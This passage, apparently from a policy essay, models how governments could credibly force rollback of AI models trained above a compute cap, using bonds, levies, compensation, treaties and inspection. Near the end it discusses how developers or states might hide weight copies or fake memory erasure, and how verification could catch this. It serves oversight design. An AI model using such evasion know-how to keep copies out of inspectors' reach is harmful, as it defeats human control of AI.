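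The president may not want the rule enforced. A week after BIS issued it, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump. Huang, who has argued for selling chips to Chinese companies, had resigned eleven days earlier during a scandal over the diversion of chips to China. Sinocism's *Trump reinstates Jensen Huang; More measures to stabilize PRC stock market* raised the possibility that Trump would rescind the rule or ignore it, as he had ignored the TikTok law, but CNA reported little sign that Nvidia would hold back from applying it. *Jensen Returns*, a podcast episode Schneider recorded with two former officials, includes the case for laws that compel officials to refuse licences. A similar law for AI models would prevent the easy renewal of licences, though a president could still decline to punish a developer that carried on without one.

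### A deposit the developer can lose

A bond puts the developer's own money at risk. Suppose that when the government announces the cap, every company with enough chips for a training run above it has to deposit K. If a company is running no pre-cap model on the day the cap takes effect, it gets its deposit back with interest. Otherwise it forfeits the whole deposit and, in the simplest case, keeps the model.

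| Deposit (K) | What the developer does with a finished model | What racing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keeps it running and loses the deposit | 2 |
| 8 | Keeps it running and loses the deposit | −1 |
| 10 | Withdraws it and recovers the deposit | −2 |

A developer that races and keeps the model earns 7 − K, where K is the deposit it loses, so a deposit above 7 removes the gain from racing. Once the model is trained, the 3 spent on training can't be recovered, so the developer compares only the 9 it could still earn with the deposit it would lose. If K is above 9, it withdraws the model voluntarily.

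The difference between 7 and 9 matters when there are two developers. Suppose K is 8 and, as before, a developer that falls behind a rival loses 2. If the rival races, it will keep its model running. The other developer then loses 2 by staying out and only 1 by racing, so it races too. If K is 10, a rival that races will withdraw its model on the cap date. The other developer then loses nothing by staying out, and it loses 2 by racing whatever the rival does.

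If forfeiture is automatic, developers can no longer protect themselves by racing together, as they could in the five-developer example, because each company that races loses its deposit however many others do the same.

The deposit can be smaller if the government might also withdraw the model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, in which case the developer gets its deposit back. Racing then has a payoff of −2 if the government withdraws the model and 7 − K if it doesn't, so any deposit K above 5 deters racing.

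Companies that intend to obey the cap would lose only the use of their money for a few months. If one unit is $100 million, a deposit of 10 units is $1 billion. Borrowing that for half a year at 6% would cost $30 million, minus the interest earned on the deposit. The government still needs a law that takes effect well before the cap, but companies might resist a refundable deposit less than an immediate ban on training. To enforce the deposit, the law could forbid cloud providers to rent large numbers of chips to companies that refuse to pay it.

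If the developer forfeits its deposit only for running the model after the cap date, it keeps whatever it gained before then. In the earlier variation where the developer earned 4 before rollback, it could race, withdraw the model on the last day and still be 1 ahead, however large the deposit. The government could instead take 2 of the deposit for training the model and the rest for running it after the cap date. A developer that raced and then withdrew the model would then lose 1. But this comes close to banning the training early, and developers would resist it more strongly.

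### Who can give the money back

A deposit large enough to make developers withdraw their own models can bring back the government's original problem. If K is 10, users will lose the service on the cap date unless the government promises to return the deposit anyway. Suppose the developer expects such a waiver with probability w, and learns the answer before it has to switch off the model. With a waiver it gains 7, and without one it withdraws the model and loses 2. Racing pays

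7w − 2(1 − w) = 9w − 2.

This is positive once w exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. The deposit, K, does not appear in the formula, so a deposit of 100 would deter the developer no better than one of 10. The calculation is the same as for a bare threat, with a waiver in place of an exemption.

Whoever holds the money must therefore be unable to waive the forfeiture. A bank could hold it under instructions that neither side can cancel, and pay it out on the cap date unless inspectors certify that the model is off. The legislature could still pass a law beforehand to rescue the developer, but this would be harder if the money were due to people who would complain about losing it, such as every household in the country.

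Giving a single competitor the right to the money would be a mistake. If the developer withdrew its model, the competitor would receive nothing, so it might accept a payment of 4 to give up its claim. The developer would pay 4 to keep earning 9, and would still gain 3 from racing. If millions of households held the right instead, they could not easily make such a bargain unless an official could make it for them.

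A government might reasonably want to return the deposit to a developer that proved its model safe. *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) observed that companies have little private incentive to discover the future harms of activities with no historical precedent, and a refund would give them one. But the formula for w also applies here, so a developer that puts its chance of passing the test above 22% will race. To deter it, the government would have to set a standard that few oversized models could meet, or refund only part of the deposit.

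### Bonds for coal mines

American coal mining provides decades of evidence about bonds. Federal law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide enough security in advance to pay for the work if they don't. State and federal agencies reported holding about $10.2 billion in such security, according to Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018).

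Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* reports that mining companies forfeited more than 450 bonds in 13 states in the nine years before June 2016. This is mildly encouraging for an AI bond, though forfeiting a bond for neglected land doesn't take away a service people use every day.

The larger problem is that the bonds have often had too little money behind them. Some states let coal companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay out of their own funds. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $3.86 billion in outstanding self-bonds, including $2.4 billion from companies then in bankruptcy. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended ending self-bonds. It found that coal was the only energy or mining sector it had reviewed that allowed them, and that removing the risk would require Congress to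 change the law. An AI developer's promise to pay a penalty later would be similarly weak, because a developer whose business depended on one model might have no money left after losing it.

Regulators also hesitate to make companies pay. Savage (2022) told a House committee that agencies were reluctant to use all their powers for fear of pushing coal companies into insolvency, and that states exempted some existing self-bonds when they stopped accepting new ones. A government that had let an AI developer race without a full deposit could face the same difficulty, because demanding the rest might bankrupt the company and close its service.

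Insurance companies can guarantee bonds for a fee, but the insurers can fail too. GAO's *Surface Mining* found that seven such guarantors had become insolvent since July 1985, affecting about 400 mine operators and more than $50 million in bonds. Large operators replaced 75% of their affected bonds by value, while small operators replaced only 10%. Guarantees for AI developers might be even riskier for insurers, since all the developers could forfeit on the same day. Cash would be safer for the government, but much harder for companies to provide.

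### How large could a bond be?

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991; a working paper, published in a journal in 1993) describes three limits on these bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. It compares polluters with workers, whom an employer might ask to post a bond against laziness.

Liquidity is probably the hardest of these for AI. A mine's bond has to cover the cost of restoring the land, but an AI bond has to exceed what the developer would gain by keeping the model, which could be far more than the cost of training. If an effective cap raised the value of a kept model from 10 to 20, the two thresholds would rise from 7 and 9 to 17 and 19. If an exempted model added a tenth to Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, the deposit needed to make the company withdraw the model would have to exceed $96 billion, more than the $65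 billion it raised in its spring funding round. The government would also have to estimate this value before the model existed, partly from figures supplied by a developer that wanted a small deposit.

Moral hazard arises when people can gain from conduct that others can't properly observe. An employer could keep a worker's bond by falsely accusing the worker of laziness, and a government could keep a developer's bond by falsely claiming that a model exceeded the limit. A published method for counting FLOP and an independent court would reduce this danger. The developer could also cheat, by moving the model to a friendly company before the deadline. The bond should therefore cover every copy, which would also give the developer a strong reason to guard the weights. If it published them, it couldn't stop the copies from running and would forfeit the bond.

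The American constitution forbids excessive fines, so a developer might argue that losing billions of dollars for running a harmless model is grossly disproportionate. The government could reply that the developer had agreed to the condition and could recover everything by switching off the model. It isn't clear how a court would decide.

A bond also has no further effect once the developer has lost it. A developer that forfeited the whole bond on the cap date, perhaps because it had overestimated what the model would earn, could then run the model for as long as it liked. The government could instead take part of the bond each month that the model stayed in service, which would work much like a tax.

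### Taxing the model instead of withdrawing it

A levy takes a share t of what the model earns after the cap date. The developer keeps the first 1 and a share 1 − t of the remaining 9, so racing pays

1 + 9(1 − t) − 3 = 7 − 9t.

If a levy takes a share t of later earnings, racing loses money when t is above 7/9, or about 78%. A certain levy of 78% deters a developer that cares only about its average payoff as much as a 78% chance of losing all those earnings. At a rate of 80%, the developer loses 0.2 overall by racing. If it races anyway, it keeps 1.8 of the later earnings, so it has a reason to leave the service running.

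As the earlier comparison with Fischer's capital tax showed, the government has little reason to abandon this threat, because it can collect the money while users keep the service. The developer could still lobby for a lower rate or threaten to close the service. The threat to close isn't very believable at a rate of 80%, because the developer would lose the 1.8.

The levy has to fall on earnings before the developer deducts the cost of training. An ordinary profits tax that allowed the full deduction would take only a share of the 7, so racing would still be profitable at any rate below 100%. The levy also has to reach gains that never appear as sales. Suppose 3 of the later 9 comes from using the model in the developer's own research, and the tax office can't measure it. Racing then earns the developer 7 − 6t, which is still 1 even if the government takes all the visible earnings. An hourly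 charge on chips running the model would cover research as well, but inspectors would need to see inside the data centres.

Competition weakens the levy because the rival's model stays on the market. If a developer loses 2 by being left behind, then once its rival has raced, it prefers to race too as long as 7 − 9t is above −2, which is true at every rate below 100%. A rate of 80% may keep two developers from starting, but if one races anyway, it won't stop the other from following.

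A levy also leaves a dangerous model running. The government could keep the power to withdraw such a model, but it would lose tax revenue by using it. In the five-developer example, the government gains 1 by withdrawing a single model. An 80% levy on that model would raise 7.2, so a government that cared about the money would want to leave the model running.

American states have been in this position with tobacco. In a 1998 settlement, the large cigarette makers agreed to pay the states billions of dollars a year. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states, many of which had sued the industry in the 1990s, asked for a smaller bond. A government could reduce its financial interest in an AI model by dividing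 the levy equally among the public, but then every voter would receive a little money for as long as the model stayed in service.

### Paying the people who lose

Compensation makes withdrawal easier, as Australia's gun buyback suggests, because owners have less reason to fight it. But it also rewards developers for having models to withdraw. If the government pays the developer c after a rollback, the developer gains 7 − (9 − c)p from racing, where p is the chance of rollback. A payment of 1 raises the chance of rollback needed to deter racing from 78% to 88%. A payment of 3 only covers the cost of training, but the developer still gains 1 even if rollback is certain, because it also keeps what it earned before the rollback.

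*The Taking of Land: When Should Compensation Be Paid?* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) analyses this problem for land that a government may need for a road. It shows that full compensation leads owners to build too much, because an owner who will receive the full value of a house has no reason to consider that the government may soon knock it down. Paying nothing, or a fixed sum that doesn't depend on what the owner builds, removes this effect. But the paper also finds a case for compensation if the government ignores costs outside its budget, because it might otherwise take too much land. The AI developer's problem is closer to the first result, since the difficulty with a rollback threat is that the government is too reluctant to carry it out.

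Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extends the argument to changes in the law generally. He compares the risk that a law will change to the risk that a product will stop selling, and argues that investors should bear both because they will then take both into account, and can spread the risk or buy insurance. Insurance against rollback at a fair price would cost our developer 9p. Its average result would still be 7 − 9p, so insurance would not make racing more profitable on average, though it might encourage a cautious company to race. The government could also learn from the price how credible insurers thought its threat was.

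Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, points out that changing a durable investment often costs more than building it differently from the start, which is a reason for leniency towards things people built under the old rules. A factory that has just installed one kind of filter may reasonably keep it after the government begins to require a better one. This is a good argument for sparing models that developers trained before anyone expected a cap, but it is much weaker when the developer knew the cap was coming and could have trained a smaller model.

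The government could therefore compensate owners only for models they had finished before it announced the cap. Like an exemption for those models, this would not encourage developers to race unless they expected the announcement.

Paying users would be better for deterrence than paying developers, because it reduces opposition to rollback without directly rewarding developers for racing. But compensating a hospital for a month of lost work only moves the loss to taxpayers. The government could reduce the loss by helping the hospital prepare a lawful substitute. In the five-developer example, the government would want to withdraw all five models if such preparation cut the users' loss from 15 to below 10.

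Users who expect full compensation may rely too heavily on a model that will be rolled back, just as a landowner might build a house in the path of a planned road. Developers would also gain, because customers would sign up more readily. A government could avoid most of this by offering a fixed amount based on what users had spent before the announcement, or by paying only for the move to a lawful model.

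### When the law may require payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. When a regulation only restricts the use of property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. No court has applied this test to a rollback of AI models under a compute cap.

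Whether the government would owe developers compensation could depend heavily on the form of the rollback. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers without paying people who had lawfully acquired them before the ban. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it ruled that the government had to pay farmers when it required them to hand over part of their raisin crop. An order to stop running a model looks more like the ban on selling feathers. If the government took the weights for its own use, the developer would have a stronger claim to compensation. A sealed copy held by a court during an appeal would probably fall between the two.

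An early and clear announcement should also help the government defend against compensation claims. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but ruled that a pesticide maker could not expect secrecy for data it submitted while the law allowed officials to disclose them. A developer that trains a model after Congress has passed a rollback law would be in a similar position. The government's protection isn't absolute, because the Court ruled in 2001 that people who buy land after a restriction takes effect may still be able to claim compensation for it.

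Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a government before international arbitrators. An American developer couldn't use one against the United States, but it might use one against another country that withdrew the developer's model. Arbitrators often accept that a government need not pay compensation for a general, non-discriminatory rule that serves a public purpose. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), which concerned a Californian ban on a petrol additive, the tribunal made an exception for cases where the government had given the investor specific assurances that it would not impose such a rule.

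Germany had to compensate power companies after reversing its nuclear policy. In 2010 it extended the permitted lives of its reactors, but a few months later, after the Fukushima disaster, it decided to close them early. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the closure law in 2016 but required compensation for some losses, including investments that companies had made in reliance on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in total. Vattenfall, a Swedish company that received more than half of this, dropped its treaty claim. A government that promises stable rules to persuade an AI developer to build in its country, and then threatens to withdraw the developer's models, could have to pay similar compensation.

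## Can a treaty hold each state to withdrawing its own models?

A government that rolls back models on its own gives up useful services, and its only gain is a safer world. Under a treaty, its rival has to withdraw models too, which may make it worth carrying out a rollback that the government would otherwise abandon. But each state would most like to keep its own pre-cap models in use while the other withdraws its models, so each has a reason to cheat.

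### A bargain between two rivals

Suppose that withdrawing its own models costs each of two states 6 a year in lost services and research. The other state's withdrawal is worth 8 a year to it, because its rival loses a commercial and military advantage and one source of danger is gone. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section's examples.)

| | State B withdraws | State B keeps its models |
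|---|---|---|
| **State A withdraws** | 2 each | A loses 6, B gains 8 |
| **State A keeps its models** | A gains 8, B loses 6 | 0 each |

A state is 6 better off that year if it keeps its models, whatever the other state does. If the treaty lasted only a year, both states would keep their models and get 0, although each would get 2 if both withdrew them.

A longer treaty can work if cheating has consequences. Each state could stay honest as long as the other does, and put its own models back into service for good once it catches the other cheating. If δ is again the value today of receiving 1 next year, honesty is worth 2/(1 − δ). A cheat that inspectors catch after one year gets 8 and nothing afterwards, so honesty pays when

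2/(1 − δ) ≥ 8,

which means that δ must be at least 0.75. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the cheat gets 8 + 8δ, and δ must be at least 0.87.

If cheating would go undetected for n years, a government will comply only if δⁿ ≥ 0.75. A government that values next year at 80% of this year will comply only if inspectors can detect cheating within about 15 months. The ministers in the earlier example, whose risk of losing office lowered their discount factor to about 0.71, would cheat even if inspectors needed only a year.

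Faster inspection also makes the threat to developers more credible. A developer has less reason to expect its government to quietly spare its model if foreign inspectors would soon notice and the treaty would collapse. Inspection can't guarantee cooperation, though. If each state expects the other to keep its models, neither gains by withdrawing its own, so the treaty can fail from the start.

The punishment depends on the honest state being able to restore its models. If it has deleted the weights, the other state can cheat and collect the payoff of 8 every year, and no discount factor is high enough to deter it. Keeping sealed copies under inspection would preserve the punishment, but domestic lobbying, which deletion would end, would continue.

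### What inspectors could detect

A state can't secretly offer a withdrawn model to millions of people, but it could run a hidden copy for a few researchers or soldiers. The MIRI draft treaty forbids groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 can hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. A hidden copy might therefore fit on a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring.

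Such limited cheating is harder to detect, but it may also be less tempting. If the hidden copy is worth 1 a year, a government that cheats gets 3 a year instead of 2. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would then stay honest even if inspectors took ten years to find the copy. If the copy is worth 4 a year because it speeds up research, inspectors must be able to find it in less than four years to keep the same government honest.

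AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to data centres and the right to question employees could make a secret training run extremely difficult. That argument is weaker for rollback, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Questioning employees may be more useful here than counting chips, since even a small secret project needs people who know about it.

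### When one state is ahead

Unlike the two states in the example, the United States and China don't have equally good models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind. Suppose the leading state loses 9 by withdrawing its models and gains only 5 from the other's withdrawal, while the trailing state loses 4 and gains 10. The leading state would be 4 worse off, so it would refuse. If the trailing state offered concessions worth 5, perhaps on trade, each would be 1 better off.

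Open weights make it harder for states to exchange promises to withdraw their models. Chinese developers have published many of their best models, and their government can't recall the copies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. Both figures exceed the MIRI draft's limit, and anyone can download the models. A treaty could stop large data centres from offering such models, but each state would get less from the other's promise to withdraw them. The state whose developers had kept their weights private would give up more by withdrawing its models.

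### Building models to trade away

A cap negotiated over several years gives states time to improve their bargaining positions. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) studies this problem for countries that have postponed negotiating binding limits on emissions. Such countries emit too much while they wait, because each bears only part of the damage. Beccherle and Tirole find that the delay does more harm when countries also try to secure a favourable position in the coming talks. Three effects, which they call brinkmanship, effort substitution and raising rival's cost, lead to high emissions even after the agreement.

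A state could gain by training a model it expects to withdraw. Suppose, as economists often do, that negotiators split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. Before the talks, State A spends 1 training an extra model that would leave State B worse off by 3 if the talks failed. An agreement is now worth 3 more to B, and A can extract half of that, or 1.5, in better terms. A is 0.5 ahead even though it withdraws the model as soon as the treaty takes effect. If both states do this, their advantages cancel out and each has wasted 1.

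A government in this position may not want its own developers to believe its rollback threat. It might even encourage them to train larger models, so it has more to offer. Britain's last-minute battleship orders before the Washington conference apparently served the same purpose.

Negotiators could weaken this incentive by agreeing that models finished after a given date will earn their owners no concessions. They would have to agree on the date early, while neither side had much to lose from it. Even then, B would still want to be rid of a dangerous new model, so the rule would be hard to keep.

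Beccherle and Tirole also apply their argument to forward and bankable permits, which allow emissions later. A government could similarly give its developers ten-year licences to run pre-cap models just before the talks. It could then tell its rival that withdrawal would mean compensating every licence holder, and ask for more in return.

### How long should the treaty last?

Harstad (2016), in *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, analysed countries that repeatedly choose how much to pollute and how much to invest in green technology. Without a treaty, they pollute too much and invest too little. But a short-term agreement on emissions can leave every country worse off than no agreement, because of hold-up. A country that has invested in clean energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others demand larger cuts from it in the next round of talks. Countries that foresee this invest less.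 A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center cites a 2008 press report in which countries seeking concessions argued that Denmark and similar countries had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

For AI, the equivalent of clean energy would be good models within the cap, along with hospitals and companies that could manage without larger ones. A state that prepared well could withdraw its pre-cap models easily, and its rival might then ask it to withdraw more. If states renegotiated the treaty every two years, they would have a reason to stay dependent on the old models. Because of this and the incentive that Beccherle and Tirole describe, states may build too many models to trade away and too few substitutes for them.

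A long treaty reduces the problem, but circumstances can change. In Harstad's model, nobody knows exactly how costly pollution will be in the distant future, so the best treaty length balances the benefit to investment against the risk of setting the wrong limits. Better algorithms create similar uncertainty about where to set a compute cap. States might keep the duty to withdraw pre-cap models fixed for decades while reviewing the cap itself every few years. Harstad also finds that agreements should be tougher and last longer when countries can easily copy one another's technology, as AI developers often can.

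In an earlier version of the paper, Harstad (2009) found that renegotiation could lead to the best joint outcome for the countries. But developers racing to train models before a cap would see it as another chance to get an exemption, especially if both governments faced complaints from users.

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, ask how many countries will join an environmental agreement. If a treaty can specify investments as well as emissions, its members can avoid hold-up, but most countries prefer to stay out and benefit from the members' efforts. If it can't specify investments, participation can be much higher, because only large groups commit to a long agreement. A country that stays out may leave the others with a short agreement and weak investment, so it has a reason to join.

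The parallel with AI is closest for countries outside the two leading powers. The United States and China could agree to a cap for no more than a year at a time until other countries with large data centres joined. This threat would work only if those countries wanted a lasting cap. Some might prefer a short one, because they could use the time to prepare their own training run exceeding the cap.

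### Hostages, sanctions and chips

In *Credible Commitments*, Oliver Williamson (1983) argued that firms can make their promises more believable by exchanging hostages, valuable things that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. He assumed that firms can't rely on courts to settle every dispute well, and states can rely on them even less. The best hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but of little use to the party that holds it, because otherwise the holder may look for an excuse to keep it.

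A fairly small hostage could save the treaty in the two-state example. At a discount factor of 0.7, honesty is worth about 6.7 to a state and cheating for one year is worth 8. If a state that cheats also loses a hostage worth 2 when inspectors catch it, that future loss is equivalent to losing 1.4 today. This reduces the value of cheating to 6.6, so the state stays honest.

Model weights would be a poor hostage, because the rival state could run the model. A data centre in a neutral country might be better. Its owner would lose valuable computing power if inspectors shut it down, and the rival couldn't use the chips.

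Trade sanctions can serve a similar purpose, but the state that imposes them loses business too. Once a rival has cheated, that state may prefer to negotiate and keep trading, so a threat of sanctions can be as hard to believe as a threat to withdraw a model. Tariffs that start automatically after inspectors report a violation would help, if governments let them take effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. They rely on diplomacy and economic sanctions to deal with open violations at first, and on stronger measures to disrupt dangerous projects if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

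Withholding chips is the most obvious sanction for the United States, but its existing export controls leave it less to threaten. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own. The more it succeeds, the less it will fear losing American chips. The United States could instead offer better chips as a reward for compliance, but these would also help China train models above the cap if the treaty collapsed.

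### Naming the models

A treaty can include an annex listing the models each state must withdraw, as the Washington Naval Treaty did with ships. A list leaves officials less room to decide later that a popular model doesn't qualify. The treaty would also need a rule for models finished after the list is written. It should cover every version derived from a listed model, since a developer can change a few weights and give the result a new name.

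Negotiators would first have to find out which models belong on the list. Scher and colleagues note that public data allow confident estimates of training compute for only some models. States would have to declare the rest, and inspectors would need developers' records to check the declarations. A developer might keep poor records on purpose, so the treaty could presume that any model performing above a certain level exceeded the cap unless its owner proved otherwise.

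### Withdrawing in stages

If states withdraw their models gradually and at the same time as each other, each can risk less from cheating by the others. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. If two states each have ten equally valuable models and agree to withdraw one a month, a state cheated in the first month loses a tenth of what it would have lost by withdrawing all ten at once.

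The last step is a weakness if withdrawal is permanent. When each state has one model left, a state can keep its own without consequence, because the other is about to destroy its last model and could no longer respond by keeping it. Both would foresee this, so neither would have a reason to be honest at any earlier step. States need to leave something at stake after the final withdrawal, such as a hostage, continuing trade or sealed copies that the other side could put back into use.

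Staging also gives developers more time to earn money and lobby. A treaty could limit this problem by withdrawing the newest models first, which the fewest users depend on. Developers would also have rushed to finish these models before the cap, so the developers that raced would lose their models first.

### Who may grant an exception

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to join, but they want changes to require the approval of only a few parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Each founder could veto new thresholds and exceptions, so if the draft required rollback, the United States could not exempt an American model without China's consent.

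Such a treaty would not stop the two states from exempting their models together. If growing reliance on AI raised each state's withdrawal loss from 6 to 9 in the two-state example, mutual withdrawal would leave each state 1 worse off, and both would vote for a joint exemption. Developers in the two countries could help each other without any contact, by making their models indispensable at home. Giving states with no pre-cap models a council seat and a veto might make a joint exemption harder to pass, although their citizens may use the same models.

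A veto that prevents exemptions can also block punishment. If the council has to agree unanimously that a state has cheated, the accused state can veto the finding. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, when one member demands a short-notice inspection in another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A rollback treaty could likewise impose penalties unless every member except the accused voted against them.

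In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a single state can obstruct enforcement even though it cannot veto penalties. A member that wins a dispute can get permission to retaliate unless all members, including the winner, agree to refuse it. But appointing judges to the appeals body requires every member's agreement. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. A country that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. An AI treaty would therefore also need to prevent any single member from blocking the appointment or payment of inspectors.

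### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are not negotiating a compute cap. In September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two governments had kept chip export controls out of the preparatory talks, so Washington was not offering chips in exchange for limits on AI.

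In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. His remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), included no commitment to slow development, and the two countries would go on competing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

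The presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the two-state game, a state will cheat at any discount factor below 1 if nobody can detect it, so an agreement like this one would do little to make a rollback believable.

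American officials have also rejected the kind of institution a rollback treaty would need. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that, on the day of his speech against "globalist regulation", Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Trump may have meant separate national rules. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Xi has called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, but that is also well short of agreeing to withdraw Chinese models.

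People who think a binding deal is possible put more weight on what governments could do than on what they have said. AI Frontiers treats a lack of political will as the main obstacle. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that people need time to learn how to control AI and that the two countries could help create that time. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist yet, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is more doubtful, although its full title includes advice not to count them out either.

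ChinaTalk argues that the United States might not need a deal to slow down. It estimates that Chinese developers, who learn a lot from American models and methods, would be 13 or 14 months behind without them. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, and think a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

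ChinaTalk's argument is much weaker for rollback. A country that delays its next model keeps its current ones, but a country that withdraws its best models immediately gives up part of its lead. Chinese companies may also have already learned most of what they can from America's best models. If the American government withdrew those models without a treaty, it would be like the state that loses 6 while its rival gains 8, and developers know this.

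## Would a partial rollback be more believable than a full one?

A government that doubts it would withdraw a popular model could threaten a milder measure, such as forbidding the developer to improve the model or use it for research while leaving the service running. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, says a compute cap should ideally let people keep using existing models, because this makes the cap politically easier. But the milder measure would also let the developer keep more of what it gained by racing to train the model before the cap.

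In the running example, training costs 3 and the developer earns 1 before the cap takes effect and another 9 if it keeps the model. Suppose the 9 has three equal parts: 3 from selling the model as it stands on the cap date, 3 from selling improved versions, and 3 from using the model in the developer's own research. (The split is as invented as the total.) If a measure removes R of the 9, and the developer thinks the government will carry it out with probability p, racing pays

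7 − pR.

The measure deters the developer only if pR, the probability that it is carried out times the amount it removes, is above 7. A full rollback removes all 9, so p has to exceed about 78%. If the measure removes only 8, p has to exceed about 88%. A measure that removes 7 or less can't deter the developer even if it is certain to be carried out.

### Deleting the weights

A regulator can order a company to delete a model, as the FTC has done, but it can't easily check that no copy remains. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with many copies of the weights, and save more copies at different stages. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a reliable log of the training wouldn't prove that no copy remains, because somebody might have reconstructed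 the weights from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The developer would be in the best position to do this.

It is easier to show that a particular machine no longer holds the model. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector makes the machine fill its memory with numbers, leaving no room for anything else. The machine calculates them from a short starting value, and each number depends on earlier ones. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen places and allows very little time for an answer. A machine that had kept part of a model would be missing some of the numbers and couldn't recalculate them in time. In the tests described in samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in the millisecond allowed, but replacing a missing number took at least 65,536 steps.

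An operator might fake the erasure of one machine's memory with help from another machine. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that inspectors can prevent this without fully isolating the machine, as long as its connection to any helper is slow enough. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) was the first practical comparison of such methods and found them feasible, although slow devices could need several seconds. AI servers would take longer because they have far more memory. samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, or more than a day including its disks. Inspectors would also have to wipe every machine at the same time, since the operator could otherwise move the model from one to another.

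Even a successful wipe doesn't show whether copies exist on other machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing devices on every cable into or out of a data centre. The devices would record a short fingerprint of all the data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint. But they would need to be in place before training began, and a developer racing to train before the cap has no reason to install them unless the law requires it. Proving that a copy does exist is much easier. *Proof of Retention* describes how a company can show that it still holds a file without revealing the contents. A court could use this to confirm that a sealed copy still existed after an appeal, but not that it was the only copy.

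Hidden copies matter less for deterrence than for safety. A company could use a hidden copy only in secret, which might be worth only a small part of the 9. But if the model is dangerous in the hands of a few people, one hidden copy could defeat the purpose of withdrawing it.

*Model locking* could make deletion less important. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes AI chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that an oversight body can keep the model from running outside approved facilities by withholding the key. The developer could still misuse the model inside an approved facility, and a government would have to require such chips before the race began.

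### Closing the service

Closing the public service is the easiest rollback to carry out, but it serves the government poorly because users lose all access to the model while the developer keeps it for research. In the example, closure removes 6 of the 9, so the developer still gains 1 by racing even if closure is certain.

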